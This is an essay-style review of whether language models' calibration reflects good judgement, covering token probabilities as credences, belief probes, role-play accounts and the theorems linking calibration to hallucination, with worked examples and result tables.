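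If Nakkiran and colleagues are right that a model can learn a separate correction for each kind of question, training pushes it towards calibration over narrower classes. A more capable model can presumably distinguish more kinds of passage. This suggests a more plausible version of the coupling claim, that more capable models are calibrated over more classes, even if their average calibration stays the same. But these are classes of text, so the improvement is still in predicting what people write.

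### Whether low loss could be the virtue

Dunn notes that every proper scoring rule splits into a calibration part and a part that reflects resolution, so log loss rewards both. A supporter of the coupling claim could say that the virtue is low loss and that calibration is only a sign of it. On this view, forecaster A lacks the virtue because its loss is high. But calibration is a poor sign of low loss, since a model that ignores context is calibrated too.

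Loss falls as models become more capable, but partly because people judge a base model's capability by its loss. To that extent, the claim that the two improve together is nearly circular.

Low loss also reflects knowledge as well as judgement. Suppose an expert and a novice answer the same two-way questions. The expert is always 99% sure and is right 95% of the time, while the novice is always 70% sure and is right 70% of the time. The expert's average log loss is 0.24, of which 0.04 comes from overconfidence. The novice's is 0.61, with none from overconfidence. The expert is a much better source of answers, but the novice knows better how far to trust his own. If that is what good judgement means, then treating low loss as the virtue replaces a claim about judgement with a claim about knowledge.

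That isn't entirely fair to log loss, which can also reward a good response to evidence. Suppose two people give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, one because she knows it is fair and the other because he has no idea how biased it is. A single toss can't show the difference, and the same blog post reports a proof that no loss function of the usual kind would make a model represent this sort of uncertainty faithfully. A series of tosses can. After ten heads in a row, the first person still says 50%. If the second began by treating every bias as equally likely, his next forecast follows a formula that Dawid gives:

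probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

That is 11/12, or about 92%. A model trained on many records of such coins, with every bias equally common, would minimize its log loss by making the same adjustment. So training on text can teach a model to change its confidence by the right amount, which is part of good judgement on almost any account.

We can't tell from the total loss how much of an improvement comes from weighing conflicting evidence better. A model could lower its loss on medical text just by memorizing more drug names. Supporters of the coupling claim need evidence that the weighing itself improves, for example from tests that give every model the same facts and compare how well each adjusts its confidence.

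## Whether token probabilities express anyone's degree of belief

Well-judged confidence requires a credence, or degree of belief, and someone who holds it. A weather almanac can be well calibrated, but nobody would credit it with good judgement, because it doesn't believe anything. If a language model's token probabilities aren't credences, their calibration may be no more of an epistemic virtue than the almanac's.

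Researchers often write as though models do have credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about this practice:

- Semantic: when researchers say that a model is 75% confident of something, they usually mean it literally.
- Metaphysical: it is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Epistemic: even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

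To defend the semantic claim, they consider whether "75% confident" could be shorthand for a token probability, or for a number that is useful for flagging unreliable answers. They reject the first reading because researchers ascribe confidence to models about films and medicine, not just about which token comes next. Against the second, they point out that many of these researchers, including Kadavath and colleagues, want models to be honest about their own confidence, which only makes sense if models have confidence to report.

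The metaphysical claim is about credences as mental states that help cause behaviour. A machine can have the same kind of state as a person only if what matters is the state's role rather than its material, a view philosophers call functionalism. The best argument that models have such states is that these states would explain what models can do. A model that finds its way around a simulated building by typing "move left" and "move right", and then describes the layout, may have degrees of confidence about where things are. But Keeling and Street note that it might instead have learned statistical patterns in how people write about such places.

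### Three bridges from tokens to propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, whereas a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Inferring credences from token probabilities therefore requires what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They examine three such principles and reject them all.

Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.50, "yes" 0.10, "sure" 0.05, "No" 0.20 and "probably" 0.12. The remaining 0.03 goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle".

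| Bridge principle | What it takes the credence to be | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The probability of "Yes" | 0.50 |
| Additive | The total for "Yes" and all tokens that mean the same | 0.65 |
| Normalised | The additive total, divided by the total for all tokens that mean yes or no | 0.65 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.76 |

The simple principle fails because it counts only the probability of "Yes", when "yes" and "sure" also affirm the claim. The additive principle includes them, but it gives the model a credence of 0.65 in the claim and 0.20 in its denial. These should add up to 1, but their sum is 0.85.

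The normalised principle makes the probabilities sum to one by leaving out tokens like "triangle", which express no attitude to the claim, but it also leaves out "probably", which does. Keeling and Street object that if "Yes" counts because of what it means, "probably" should count too. If a model gave "probably" 0.98 and "No" 0.02, the normalised principle would assign it zero credence that Fincher directed the film, although it nearly always answers that he probably did.

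An obvious fix is to assign each word a degree of confidence, such as 100% for "Yes", 70% for "probably" and 0% for "No", and take the average. In the original case this again gives about 0.76. But people say "Yes" when they are only fairly sure, and the average combines how likely the model is to give a reply with how much confidence the reply expresses. A model that says "Yes" half the time and "No" the other half would get 0.5, the same as a model that always says the chances are even.

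Multiple-choice tests avoid this problem, but they don't show that the probability of a letter is a credence.

The numbers also depend on the temperature setting, which users can choose. In the example, the normalised figure is 0.76 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.74 at 2. A user can hardly change what a model believes by adjusting how varied its replies are. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, which seems a fair answer to this particular problem.

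They are more open to estimating confidence by sampling many replies, which is how Nakkiran and colleagues later measured answer calibration, but they note that nobody has explained why the spread of replies should indicate a credence. The later theory explains why the spread should match how often a base model is right. This match isn't yet a reason to call the spread a belief, since an almanac's figures also match the weather.

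### The same answer in different contexts

Keeling and Street note that models can give different probabilities in reply to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", though the questions mean the same thing. A bridge principle linking token probabilities to degrees of belief would therefore also have to specify which wording counts.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much the surrounding text changes an answer's token probabilities. Five open post-trained models, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, gave their best guesses to questions from four datasets and stated the probability that each guess was right. Kim and Kang then computed the same answer's token score in several contexts. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a two-token answer with probabilities of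 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

| | After the bare question | After the prompt that produced the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average token score | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one | 0.568 | 0.757 |

Kim and Kang found that the average token score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset with the bare question, but above it in all 20 with the original prompt. So most of these models looked underconfident or overconfident about the same answers, depending on the text that came before them. The context also affected whether token scores were better than stated probabilities at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Stated probabilities scored 0.702 on that test, between the token scores' results in the two contexts.

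Much of the difference probably comes from how replies are worded rather than from doubt about the facts. After a bare question, an assistant may be about to write a full sentence, and a one-word answer then gets a low probability even if the assistant has no doubt that it is right. Two of Kim and Kang's other results fit this explanation. Most of the change appeared once the prompt asked for only a short guess, and the effect on ranking was much smaller when the models had to answer with a letter. The effect was also weaker in base models, though it didn't disappear. Token scores evidently reflect both confidence about what is true and the likely wording of the reply.

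Stated confidence had problems too. Some trivia questions have several accepted answers, such as two names for the same person. When Kim and Kang gave models different accepted answers to the same question, the models' stated confidence differed by about 15 percentage points on average. Their confidence was only about 6 points higher for the right answer than for another model's plausible wrong one.

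People's answers also depend on how they are asked. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) describes an audience member objecting to talk of language models' beliefs. The speaker replies that it isn't clear exactly what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. This is a good reply to anyone who demands perfect stability. But a person's confidence in a trivia answer would not normally rise from 15% to 73% because someone asked for a short reply, so a token probability is at best a very indirect measure of a degree of belief.

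### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model might have beliefs that its token probabilities reveal only poorly. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue for looking inside the network, where researchers can read and alter every number. They also argue that a model trained only to predict text might still track the truth, because doing so could help it predict. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and we track the truth in some areas because it helps us do that.

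The usual tool is a probe, a small separate model that takes the network's internal activity as it processes a sentence and tries to tell whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
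- Coherence: the signal respects logic and doesn't change with the wording. A model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false.
- Uniformity: the same signal works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the signal to decide what to write, so altering the signal changes the output in the right way.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe has detected truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined probes that were over 80% accurate on simple facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

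Researchers can only test a probe's accuracy on settled questions, where the truth is also what most people say. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could be detecting whether most Westerners believe a sentence, rather than whether it is true. Coherence doesn't rule this out, since popular opinion can be fairly coherent too. The distinction between truth and popular belief is the most important one for the dispute about calibration, because predicting text would require a signal for what people believe.

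Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, as well as statements about things they had made up, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." A model can't have learned whether the made-up statements are true. Standard probes often confidently labelled them true or false, and transferred poorly from one subject to another.

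Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third category, "neither", and it did better on both counts. They found that the signals for true and false were not simply opposites, so a statement could lack support without counting as false. This resembles the difference between disbelieving a claim and having no view on it. But the made-up statements all contain unfamiliar names, so the probe may be partly detecting unfamiliarity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that researchers need to check whether invented names are a good stand-in for ordinary ignorance.

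To test use, they also shifted the network's internal activity along the direction their probe associated with truth, just before the word that would make a statement true or false. This affected the probability of the correct word more than that of a random word of the same length. The extra effect was 0.44 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.16 for one of the simpler probes. So something related to truth influences token probabilities, as someone who thinks models have beliefs would hope.

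None of this yet shows that a model has credences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that an ordinary probe's score of 0.5 might mean that the model is unsure, or only that the probe can't read the model. Their own method returns a set of labels that is guaranteed to include the correct one with a chosen frequency. This guarantee concerns the probe's errors and doesn't measure how strongly the model believes anything. Keeling and Street add that a signal that tracks truth needn't be a belief, since a system could have desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions.

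### One degree of belief behind many decisions

Another approach infers a belief from what a model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could predict how a model responds to many different requests about the same case. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of deception, and social science experiments with unknown results. They used 16 prompts for each case, three to get a judgment of likelihood and 13 to get a decision.

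Some of the decisions were the same choice in different forms. A model might be told to act if the chance of an event was above 33%, told that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 0.4 should act in all three cases. The bet is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points on average.

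Smolin and Wilder assumed that each decision depends on a hidden degree of belief z:

ln(chance of acting ÷ chance of not acting) = α + β × ln(z ÷ (1 − z))

Here α and β depend on the prompt, and β is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated z from some of a model's replies and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. They remained accurate for forms of the decision and subjects that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their threshold for acting often changed with the wording, for example rising when the choice was a bet.

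These results answer part of Keeling and Street's scepticism about stated confidence, namely their objection that sampling makes any one report a matter of chance. In the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other replies combined, so one report can be informative even though sampling is random. Kim and Kang's less encouraging results came from small models, and small models did poorly in this test too.

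The evidence supports the idea that capable assistants have something like credences, but it doesn't show that their token probabilities are those credences. Smolin and Wilder inferred the underlying credence from decisions and stated probabilities. Their test requires a model that follows instructions, so it is hard to apply to a base model. It also measures consistency rather than calibration, since a model could act consistently on a credence of 0.9 in things that happen only half the time.

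Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle what belief is. A formula for kidney risk would pass their kidney test perfectly if a program turned its output into 16 kinds of reply, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. A functionalist can answer that belief requires much more varied use than this, and that the capable models passed in three unrelated areas.

### Whose credence it would be

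Even if there are credences somewhere in a language model, it isn't obvious who holds them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. It keeps a range of possible characters rather than settling on one at the start, and each new piece of text narrows the range. The characters may seem to have beliefs, but on this view the simulator has none of its own.

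If that is right, a token probability combines two kinds of doubt:

probability of an answer = Σ (probability of an author) × (probability that this author gives the answer)

Suppose one model has learned that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but the text so far leaves a 25% chance that the author is careless. Informed authors always name Fincher, and careless ones do so 20% of the time, so the model gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.8. A second model assigns no probability to the author being careless, but it has only partly learned the fact and also gives "Fincher" 0.8. Only the second model's 0.8 looks like a degree of belief about who directed the film. If the prompt added that the answers came from a reliable film encyclopedia, the first model's probability would rise to 1 and the second's would stay at 0.8.

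Worked examples in a prompt, much like the encyclopedia, reduce uncertainty about what kind of author is writing. The spread of probabilities in the experiments on answer calibration therefore probably reflected, in large part, uncertainty about the facts. In ordinary text, uncertainty about the author may contribute far more to the spread.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show that variation in a model's replies need not express anyone's uncertainty. A person playing the game thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A model gives consistent answers but doesn't normally choose an object. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits its answers, and it may name a different one if the player regenerates the reply. Suppose it names a candle in 40% of these replies. The character in each reply seems quite sure, and nobody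 is 40% confident that the object was a candle, because there was no object.

Functionalists reply that a system can play many characters and still have beliefs. A novelist draws on the same knowledge of the world to write both a fool and an expert. Suppose that one internal state leads the model to write "Fincher" when the character is a film critic, to avoid the name when the character is a liar, and to revise its answer when new evidence appears. That state would function as a belief, and it would belong to the model, whichever character was speaking. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's intervention slightly supports this view, but they used only plain statements, so their results don't show that one signal guides different characters.

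This reply makes it more plausible that models have beliefs, but it also separates those beliefs from token probabilities. The model would believe that Fincher directed the film while giving his name a low probability in the liar's answer, and both the belief and the probability would be correct. If so, next-token calibration shows that the model predicts its characters well, and we would need other evidence to assess its own credence.

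Smolin and Wilder consider three possible holders of a belief: the model, a persona that the model adopts, or an instance (the model together with the text of one conversation). To compare models with instances, they had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning. So instances of a model have largely similar beliefs, but those beliefs can also shift differently in each instance.

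Whether anyone is calibrated depends on who holds the credences, because calibration is a property of many predictions. Most tests start a new conversation for each question, so if credences belong to instances, each instance makes only one prediction and the calibrated record combines the predictions of thousands of different believers. Someone who assigns credences to instances could appeal to Dunn's suggestion of counting the cases that would arise in similar circumstances, and ask how the same instance would do on other questions. If credences belong to the model, all the predictions have the same holder, but the role-play objection applies in full.

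Post-training might make it easier to identify whose beliefs the probabilities could express, by settling a model into one character. Shanahan and colleagues write mainly about base models, but they say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning. This complicates the coupling argument, because the evidence of answer calibration is better for the base model, while the assistant is the more plausible candidate for having the confidence.

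## What a calibrated predictor asserts when it does not know

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a person who appears nowhere in its training text. Ignoring leap years, the best forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365. Over many such people this forecast is perfectly calibrated, because any given date is right about one time in 365. But a model normally writes by sampling, picking each token at random according to its probability. It therefore names a date, which is wrong 364 times out of 365, while a careful person who knows just as little says "I don't know".

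The model and the person assign the same probability to each date. Only their answers differ, so calibration about the dates can't be what makes the person careful.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations, and Kalai and his co-authors argue that training a model to predict text would produce them even if the text contained no errors.

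### Why unseen facts lead to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this for arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from the rest of the text. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but if a model makes up a whole sentence like this, the sentence is almost certainly false.

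The proof assumes that the training text is entirely true, so its result does not depend on models copying falsehoods from people. It also assumes that the text gives no clue about which unmentioned statements are true.

Suppose 20% of the statements in new documents of this kind don't appear in the training text. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. A calibrated model must then assign at least roughly 20% of its probability to unseen statements. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

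Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it. Take one statement at random out of the training text. It is new to the rest of the text only if it appeared exactly once, so the share of statements that appear once estimates how often the next statement will be new. Kalai and Vempala's bound is then

error rate ≥ share of facts that appear once − miscalibration − small corrections

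The corrections shrink as the training text grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by more. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of what it writes about lunches. The bound doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, which appear many times in most training sets, or mistakes in arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala describe a simple procedure that is almost perfectly calibrated and has an error rate no higher than the bound, so the bound can't be raised much.

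The calibration in this theorem compares how often a model produces a piece of information with how often that information appears in text. Kalai and Vempala chose it over next-token calibration because they don't consider calibrated token probabilities very meaningful. Trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, have calibrated token probabilities but write mostly gibberish.

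### Judging statements and producing them

The 2025 paper adds questions and "I don't know" answers, and it covers more than arbitrary facts. It relies on a link between classifying statements and writing them, since a model that can't tell valid statements from errors will write errors.

Divide all the plausible things a model might write into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a test in which half the items come from the training text, which is all valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. To use the model as a classifier, count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

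err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols mean:

- err: the probability that something the model writes is an error
- err_iiv: the share of test items that the model misclassifies ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?")
- |V|/|E|: the number of possible valid outputs divided by the number of possible errors
- δ (delta): the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of the training text that does

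The proof considers two kinds of mistake. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so the model will sometimes write it. If the model wrongly rejects part of the training text, that part has low probability. When δ is small, a similar share of the model's own output must consist of low-probability statements. Valid statements can make up only a little of that share, at most |V|/|E|, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake affects only half of the test.

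For a single unknown birthday there are 364 possible errors and two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know". Suppose that documents about such people always give the date. The formula then treats the model that guesses and the careful speaker as follows:

| | Gives every date 1/365 | Always says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| δ | 0 | 1 |
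| Lowest error rate the formula allows | 0.995 | 0 |
| Actual error rate | 0.997 | 0 |

Both fail the test by rejecting the true date along with all the false ones, and they differ only in δ. Everything the careful speaker says is above the threshold and nothing in the documents is, so her δ is as large as it can be. By this measure, someone who never says anything false is as badly calibrated as possible, so calibration over text is very different from calibration in what one asserts.

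### How little δ requires

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because otherwise a simple repair would lower the log loss, which is much the same reason Błasiok and colleagues gave for ordinary calibration. Here the repair multiplies the probability of everything above the threshold by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ.

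δ is a very weak measure of calibration because it checks the model at only one threshold, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) covers the whole range of probabilities. A model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it knew nothing and almost everything it wrote was false. Requiring only a low δ lets the theorem cover more models, but it also means that a low δ is poor evidence of good judgement.

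Both papers reproduce OpenAI's chart of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions as evidence that base models are calibrated. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their theorem. The chart doesn't measure δ either, so it supports the theorems' main condition only indirectly.

### Where the 20% comes from

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

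The first 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose a training text contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, ten for each of 80 famous people and one for each of 200 obscure people. The 200 single mentions are 20% of the total, even though 71% of the people appear only once. The model may well have memorized those 200 birthdays, but their share of mentions indicates how often a new question will be about someone absent from the text, provided that people ask about the famous and the obscure in the same proportions as the text mentions them.

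The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it is

err ≥ share appearing once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With 1,000 examples, the bound guarantees nothing. If the share that appears once is 20%, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% minus δ with a million examples, and about 19% minus δ with a billion. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only when there is a very large amount of text and the model is well calibrated.

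The theorem allows the training text to include "I don't know", but a base model learns how often people write those words, not how often it lacks the answer itself. If writers admit ignorance in 30% of the documents about obscure birthdays, a calibrated model will do so about 30% of the time and invent a date the other 70%. The real share is probably much lower, since people seldom write about a birthday they don't know. *paper close reading why language models hallucinate*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the similar point that text starting to give someone's birthday usually goes on to give a date.

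### Objections to the theorems

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model that gives up calibration can avoid errors only by never producing a statement that is missing from its training text. The title of the 2024 paper, by contrast, suggests that calibration is what makes models hallucinate. Das and Srivastava keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that nothing in the text separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. Suppose at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true. Then on average at least 99.9% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, whether or not the model is calibrated.

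This extends Kalai and Vempala's result and changes its interpretation. Calibration explains why a base model makes any claims about unknown people. The errors come from making claims without evidence, and a badly calibrated model that makes such claims will also make errors.

Das and Srivastava also point out that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that appears in the source of the training text, whether or not it is true. They tested their result on small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and counted a new text as a hallucination if it couldn't pass for a review. As they predicted, the more new text a model produced, the more it hallucinated in this sense, though a text can pass for a review and still be false.

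One of the LessWrong post's two doubts about the 2025 paper is that the link between writing and classification may be trivial, because anyone can turn a language model into a classifier by setting a threshold. The proof is simple, and for most kinds of error it only replaces the question of why a model writes falsehoods with the question of why it can't classify them correctly. The proof is more informative about arbitrary facts, because no model could distinguish true claims about them from false ones.

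The other doubt is that the paper may lump together errors with different causes. The post covers only the abstract and introduction and says the rest of the paper may address this, which it does to some extent. Kalai and colleagues discuss several causes separately, including models that are too weak for a task. For example, a trigram model can't choose between "out of her mind" and "out of his mind" when the "she" or "he" comes at the start of the sentence. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, got it right.

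The distinction matters for the coupling claim because a more capable model can count letters better, but no amount of capability reveals a birthday that the training text neither states nor implies. At most, it could be better at detecting that it lacks the information.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further than these results in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claiming that every possible language model must hallucinate. They list all the models a computer could run, then define a set of "true" answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. They count any difference as a hallucination, even if the model's output is "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a system could look up answers in a database, do sums on a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". The two groups define error differently.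 Kalai and colleagues' definition is better for judging what a model asserts, because a model that admits ignorance doesn't assert a false answer.

### What a speaker may assert

Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to assert something. Timothy Williamson argued in 2000 that you should assert only what you know. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any assertion, and why it sounds absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is". Matthew Weiner has argued that an assertion only has to be true, and Jennifer Lackey that it has to be reasonable for the speaker to believe it.

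All three views count against naming a date for a stranger's birthday. The speaker doesn't know the date and has no good reason to believe the one they name is right. On Weiner's view a correct guess would be proper, but a speaker who cares about the norm shouldn't take a 1-in-365 chance of meeting it.

Before the results of a large lottery come out, it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly that her ticket has lost, even though it almost certainly has. Williamson thinks this is because you don't know it has lost. Similarly, "Her birthday isn't 7 March" is 99.7% likely to be true of a stranger, but on his view you still shouldn't assert it outright. If he is right, even a perfectly calibrated 99.7% isn't always enough to justify asserting something. Someone who thinks high probability is enough would allow the assertion.

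Sampling doesn't follow any of these norms. It produces each answer at a rate equal to its probability, so an answer with a probability of 5% comes out one time in 20, often worded as confidently as an answer with a probability of 95%. Always choosing the most probable answer would avoid improbable answers when one answer is much more probable than the rest, but it wouldn't help with the unknown birthday, because every date is improbable.

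If a base model only simulates characters, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest, it may not assert anything and so may not break any norm of assertion. But then its calibration isn't evidence that it asserts carefully, either.

A speaker can also treat assertion as a decision with costs and benefits. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

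p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score exactly when p, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the paper mistakenly prints 2). An answer that is 80% likely to be right therefore scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, which beats the 0 for "I don't know", while one that is 70% likely to be right scores −0.2. Guessing a stranger's birthday loses almost 3 points on average. When wrong answers lose no points, as in most tests of language models, even that guess is worth making.

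Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for any threshold t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and otherwise says "I don't know". This is much closer to good judgement than calibration over text is, because the model's confidence controls what it says. It resembles the skill of Sosa's hunter, who chooses her shots. The right value of t also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which calibrated probabilities don't measure. A question about a drug dose calls for a higher t than one about a birthday, even if the model is equally likely to be right about both.

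Outside a test, a speaker has more choices than answering or saying nothing, and one of them is to hedge. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, tested whether models choose words that fit their evidence. In one of their stories, someone has hidden a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two of them, the toy "has to be" in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy "may be" in either of the others. Eight post-trained open models had to choose the right expression, with these results:

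| Parameters | Correct choices | Both versions of a story correct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 8 billion | 51% to 72% | 2% to 45% |
| 70 to 72 billion | 80% to 95% | 59% to 91% |

Guessing would get about half of the single choices right. All the models did better when the evidence settled the matter than when it didn't, so they tended to err by claiming too much. The story contained all the facts they needed. The larger models did much better, but these results still show that having the evidence and choosing words to match it are separate skills.

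### Whether sampling is to blame

Supporters of the coupling argument can reply that the fault lies in sampling, not in the model. The model already has the probabilities that a careful speaker needs. It puts nearly all the probability on one date for a famous person and spreads it over the whole year for a stranger. A simple program could ask the model the same question 50 times and give an answer only if at least 75% of the replies agreed. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates would have shown that it was guessing.

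Kalai and Vempala's work supports this reply. They cite evidence, including experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, that models can often detect their own hallucinations. They see no conflict between this evidence and their theorem, because even a superintelligent model should hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately. On their account, a model that hallucinates may still be able to tell knowledge from guesswork.

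The LessWrong post also reports putting the question about Kalai's birthday to newer assistants. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both indicated they didn't know. DeepSeek's default model again invented a date three times in a row, but said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option. It could apparently detect its ignorance without acting on it by default. These were a few informal trials of post-trained models, so they show only that a model can do this.

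The reply is convincing about birthdays. A good predictor of text contains much of what a careful speaker would need, and a fairly simple rule could make use of it. But the quiz model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.72 would never answer with a threshold of 75% and would always answer with a threshold of 70%. The rule helps only if the model has resolution as well as calibration. Even then, it would miss mistakes that most writers share, such as the superstition about smashed mirrors, because most of the 50 replies could repeat them.

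Pretraining discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know something. Suppose that documents about obscure people always give a birthday. A base model that guesses at random, spreading its probability evenly over the year, has a log loss of ln 365, or about 5.9, on each date. If it moves half of its probability to "I don't know", its loss rises to about 6.6. If it moves all of its probability there, the true date has a probability of zero and the loss is infinite. Developers who want a model to admit ignorance therefore need some other way to get it to do so.

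## Whether judgement improves with capability, and what post-training changes

According to the coupling argument, post-training causes failures of judgement, but it is also when developers teach models to admit ignorance. Post-training can improve or ruin a model's calibration, depending on what the developers reward. It can also affect token probabilities differently from the confidence a model states in words.

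### The GPT-4 plots

The view that post-training worsens calibration comes largely from two plots in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and recorded the probabilities it gave to the letters A, B, C and D. The report describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

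The plots cover only lettered options, so they don't show how post-training changed GPT-4's calibration over ordinary text, on open questions or in its statements about its own confidence. If Wagner and Abend are right that an assistant should simply give its best guess, part of the change may reflect a new task rather than worse judgement.

OpenAI also reports that training on human preferences greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The base model had done only slightly better than GPT-3.5. OpenAI didn't check whether the post-training data contained the test questions, so the gain may be inflated. But avoiding common misconceptions is closer to what people mean by judgement than assigning calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice answers, and post-training seems to have helped with it.

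### What capability adds to an assistant's confidence

In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) looked for the same problem in 14 chat models. They used five multiple-choice datasets, with two prompt wordings for each, and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated (the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which could easily be chance).

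Resolution was another matter. Plaut and colleagues measured the chance that a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one, which is 50% for a model whose confidence carries no information. This chance rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83. These are some of the results:

| Model | Questions right | Chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 52% |
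| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 82% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 86% |

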